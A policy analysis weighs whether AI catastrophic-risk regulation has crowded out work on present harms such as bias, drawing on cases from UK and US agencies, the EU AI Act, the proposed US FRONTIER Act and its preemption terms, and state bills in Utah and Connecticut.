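Crowding out means that one agenda loses staff, money or legislative time because the other gains them. Suppose an agency has 20 people working on discrimination and 10 on weapons, and a year later it has 12 and 18. If its records show that managers moved eight posts from discrimination to weapons, weapons work crowded out discrimination work. If the new figures are 12 and 10, the cut had some other cause, such as a smaller budget or a minister who disliked the work. When a government or an industry opposes rules on both present harms and catastrophic risk, both agendas can lose without either crowding out the other.

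### Public attention

The best evidence on attention comes from *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits.

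Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, they were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias. But the experiments measured what people said after reading some headlines, not what editors, donors or legislators did after years of coverage. Newspapers have limited space, so stories about extinction could crowd out other stories even if readers can worry about both problems. A study of newspapers could check whether stories about extinction replaced stories about biased software or stories about something other than AI.

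Total attention to AI has also grown, which leaves more for both concerns. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Lau and colleagues report an NBC exit poll from November in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

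### Agency remits, staff and budgets

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had previously done some testing for bias, so the change moved it away from a present harm while keeping its focus on catastrophic risk.

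However, the institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on other present harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, and the government did not say it needed the bias researchers' posts for anything else.

Politics may explain the change at least as well. Earlier that week, US vice president JD Vance had attacked excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Dropping bias and free speech would have pleased the US administration, but the timing doesn't prove this was the reason.

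Britain's published budgets show that it gave the institute clear priority over existing regulators. It gave the institute's predecessor £100 million in 2023, and in 2024 it gave existing regulators £10 million to build up their AI skills. The institute has since reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But the £100 million and the £10 million were both new money, so the gap does not show that one agenda took funds from the other.

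In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and instead included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

Fairness work lost out in this case, but the Trump administration opposed it everywhere and would probably have dropped it even if weapons testing had never existed. In April 2025 the president told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, a decision unrelated to testing models for weapons risks. The administration also dropped the word "safety".

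CAISI's predecessor was too small to have displaced much other spending. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. A House draft from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money later, so Congress would still have to choose between CAISI and other programmes in the annual budget.

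The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties did not benefit the rules on general-purpose models, which kept the date that the AI Act had set in 2024. Its timing makes it look most like crowding out, since it came just before the Commission could enforce those rules.

The Commission's main explanation was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Many member states had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the duties. Industry lobbying is another explanation. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in both sets of rules, and they eventually got roughly half of what they asked for.

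The two sets of rules also draw mostly on different staff. The Commission's AI Office, which has reported more than 125 employees, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. But the AI Office will also supervise some high-risk systems that companies build on their own models, so from December 2027 its managers may have to choose between investigating a biased hiring tool and a dangerous model.

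### The FRONTIER Act from June to November

The FRONTIER Act is an example of how the agendas can compete through bargaining in Congress. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on June 4, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft combined rules for frontier developers with measures on fraud, whistleblowers, the workforce and data-centre energy use.

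The sponsors then moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced with four colleagues on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026; Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Accounts of the date differ, possibly because the draft submitted to the House is stamped July 22 and Trahan's office publicised endorsements on July 28.

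The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, and each level includes the duties of the levels above it in the table:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
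| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Have a licensed verifier assess its safety measures at least every six months |

The annual auditor would check whether a developer followed its framework, while the verifier would decide whether the developer's measures were good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the verifier would need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which is disputed. This test does not cover discrimination or ordinary injuries.

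The bill would give a new under secretary in the Commerce Department 180 days to write three sets of rules. It lets the department charge fees, but only to cover the cost of registration, and it authorises no other money. The rule-writing could compete for resources with the work on bias at NIST, which is part of the same department. If Congress passed the bill without a budget, the department might have to take staff from existing programmes.

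### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would be provisional at first. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before it was issued, unless the danger was too urgent.

The deadlines after that are tight. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0 and the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed. The Secretary must decide by day 40, and the provisional order expires on day 45. That leaves five days to issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings.

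A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That ban might have curbed the administration's informal vetting of new models in 2026.

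### What the sponsors offered in return

Many technology companies want Congress to replace state AI laws with one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told the December panel that Keith covered that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

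Sponsors who want federal rules on catastrophic risk can offer to preempt state laws in exchange for votes. If the bill preempts only state rules on catastrophic risk, federal rules replace state rules on the same subject. If it preempts more than that, people may lose state protection against present harms and gain federal protection only against catastrophic risk. In that case the federal safety rules do not themselves increase present harm, but the bill as a whole may, so the bargain creates a conflict of effect.

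The June draft's broad override covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said in a document that this would include California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarking AI content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's frontier duties dealt with catastrophic risk, but authors would have lost information about how their work was used.

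The override changed twice:

| | June draft | July bill | November summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules it overrides | Rules specifically on developing AI models | New duties on developers for disclosure and audits about catastrophic risk, and for incident reports | Only rules less protective than the federal ones |
| Time limit | Three years unless renewed | None | Full text not yet public |
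| AB 2013 | Overridden | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Replaced by federal rules | Overridden | Survive where stricter |

The July bill was narrower but permanent. The three-year limit that some descriptions of the FRONTIER Act still mention comes from the June draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the phrase "new substantive obligations" might seem to leave existing laws alone.

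Most state rules on present harms would have survived the July bill, which exempts general laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws that protect children. A state could still require bias audits, because the bill restricts auditing requirements only for catastrophic risk. The provision on incident reports is drafted less carefully, since it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" whether or not they could become catastrophic. It might block a state law that made developers report injuries chatbots cause to adults, though the same law for children would survive.

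### Who opposed the bargain

The June draft paired federal rules on catastrophic risk with an override of state consumer laws, and several AI safety groups rejected that trade. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but objected that state laws did far more for child safety and consumers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also works on AI safety, called the override a "generational mistake" and ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The union federation AFL-CIO also opposed it.

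Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft bipartisan AI bill traded away child-safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. She overstates the loss, since the draft kept general laws and state rules on the use of AI. Her objection is stronger for future laws, because many ways of preventing bias involve how a company builds a model.

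After the election, more than 50 civil rights, consumer and technology groups asked Democratic leaders to choose committee chairs who would refuse to override stronger state laws. Bolden names Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Tech Oversight Project among the organisers in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. So groups focused on present harms and groups focused on catastrophic risk have mostly worked together on preemption.

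On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version with floor preemption. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The advocates' pressure may have helped to bring about the new version, but Trahan was also in a stronger position after her party's election victory.

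A federal floor removes most of the trade, but courts would still have to compare some state laws with the federal one. Suppose federal law requires an audit every six months and lets officials see the full report, while a state requires one every three months but lets developers withhold parts of it. The state law is stricter on timing and weaker on disclosure, so a judge would have to decide whether it is "more protective" overall.

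### Time in Congress

If introduced as one bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. To avoid this, the sponsors divided most of it into 11 bills, and in the summer the House Science Committee approved those assigned to it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan lists no action after the day the bill was introduced.

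The bills on research, education and other subjects therefore moved further than the one on catastrophic risk, but all of them stalled. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). If the House had spent its time on catastrophic risk at the expense of present harms, at least one of the two agendas should have had votes.

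A dispute over whether to create a special AI committee concerns time and power in the next Congress. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, had not ruled out a select House committee. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not given his view.

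A single committee could hear evidence on both hiring software and loss of control over AI, and would avoid sending one bill to eight committees. It could also make competition worse, because one chair would decide which subject got the next hearing. Opponents of a single committee reportedly want to keep jurisdiction over their own subjects, not to favour either agenda.

Many other issues will compete for hearings in 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries that lawmakers want into Google's treatment of schools, surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security and the sale of Nvidia chips to China. The Nvidia scandal, in which the company's chief executive resigned and then returned within two weeks, may take more committee time from present harms and catastrophic risk than either takes from the other.

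### Combined bills in Utah and Connecticut

State legislators have tried to address both concerns in one bill, which needs only one set of votes. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah would have required a safety plan. It would also have required a child protection plan from large frontier developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and could foreseeably reach children. The bill passed a House committee without a dissenting vote.

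On February 12, 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, while Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts can be true, and in either case the safety plan and the child protection plan failed together after the White House objected. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, and he plans to bring the bill back.

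The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped Utah from requiring the safety plan or incident reports in HB 286, but its exception for children would have preserved the child protection plan. Preemption would therefore have removed state rules on catastrophic risk and kept a state rule on present harm, the reverse of the trade that critics feared in June.

Connecticut's broad AI law, SB 5, fared better. CCIA opposed it at a hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, warning of fragmented rules, but he signed it. The two bills show that a broad bill can pass despite industry opposition, and that legislators may find a letter from a president of their own party harder to resist, but two cases are too few to show whether combining subjects helps.

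The White House has opposed state rules on present harms as well. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's act on discrimination, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado had already weakened the act. Neither the lawsuits against it nor the federal statement came from people who wanted the state to spend more time on catastrophic risk.

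The number of state laws also makes it hard to argue that catastrophic risk dominates AI legislation. In a November 2025 analysis, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted. California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws signed by then, so frontier laws made up less than 1% of those enacted. CCIA did not divide the other 130 by subject, and some may have promoted AI instead of limiting harm. One demanding law can also take more legislative time than ten short ones. A count by subject that included hours of hearings and failed bills would be better evidence.

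### Where competition is documented

| Case | What lost | Evidence that the other agenda's gain was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi's experiments | Nothing they could detect | Absent |
| UK institute | Work on bias | Asserted; politics explains it at least as well |
| US institute | Work on fairness | Absent; the administration opposed that work generally |
| EU delay | Duties for high-risk systems | Absent; late standards and lobbying explain it better |
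| House floor time in 2026 | Bills on both agendas | Absent |
| June draft in Congress | AB 2013 and part of SB 942 | Documented, but only as a proposal |
| Utah's HB 286 | A safety plan and a child protection plan | Absent; the White House opposed the whole bill |
| Colorado's AI Act | Rules on discrimination | Absent; a company and the federal government opposed them |

Only one of these eight cases includes a documented trade between the agendas, and the sponsors narrowed that trade within two months. Because these are prominent cases rather than a random sample, they cannot show how often competition happens. It may be more common inside agencies, where a manager can assign the only available engineer to a weapons test instead of a bias complaint without outsiders knowing. Agencies that handle both kinds of work could reveal such choices by publishing the staff hours they spend on each.
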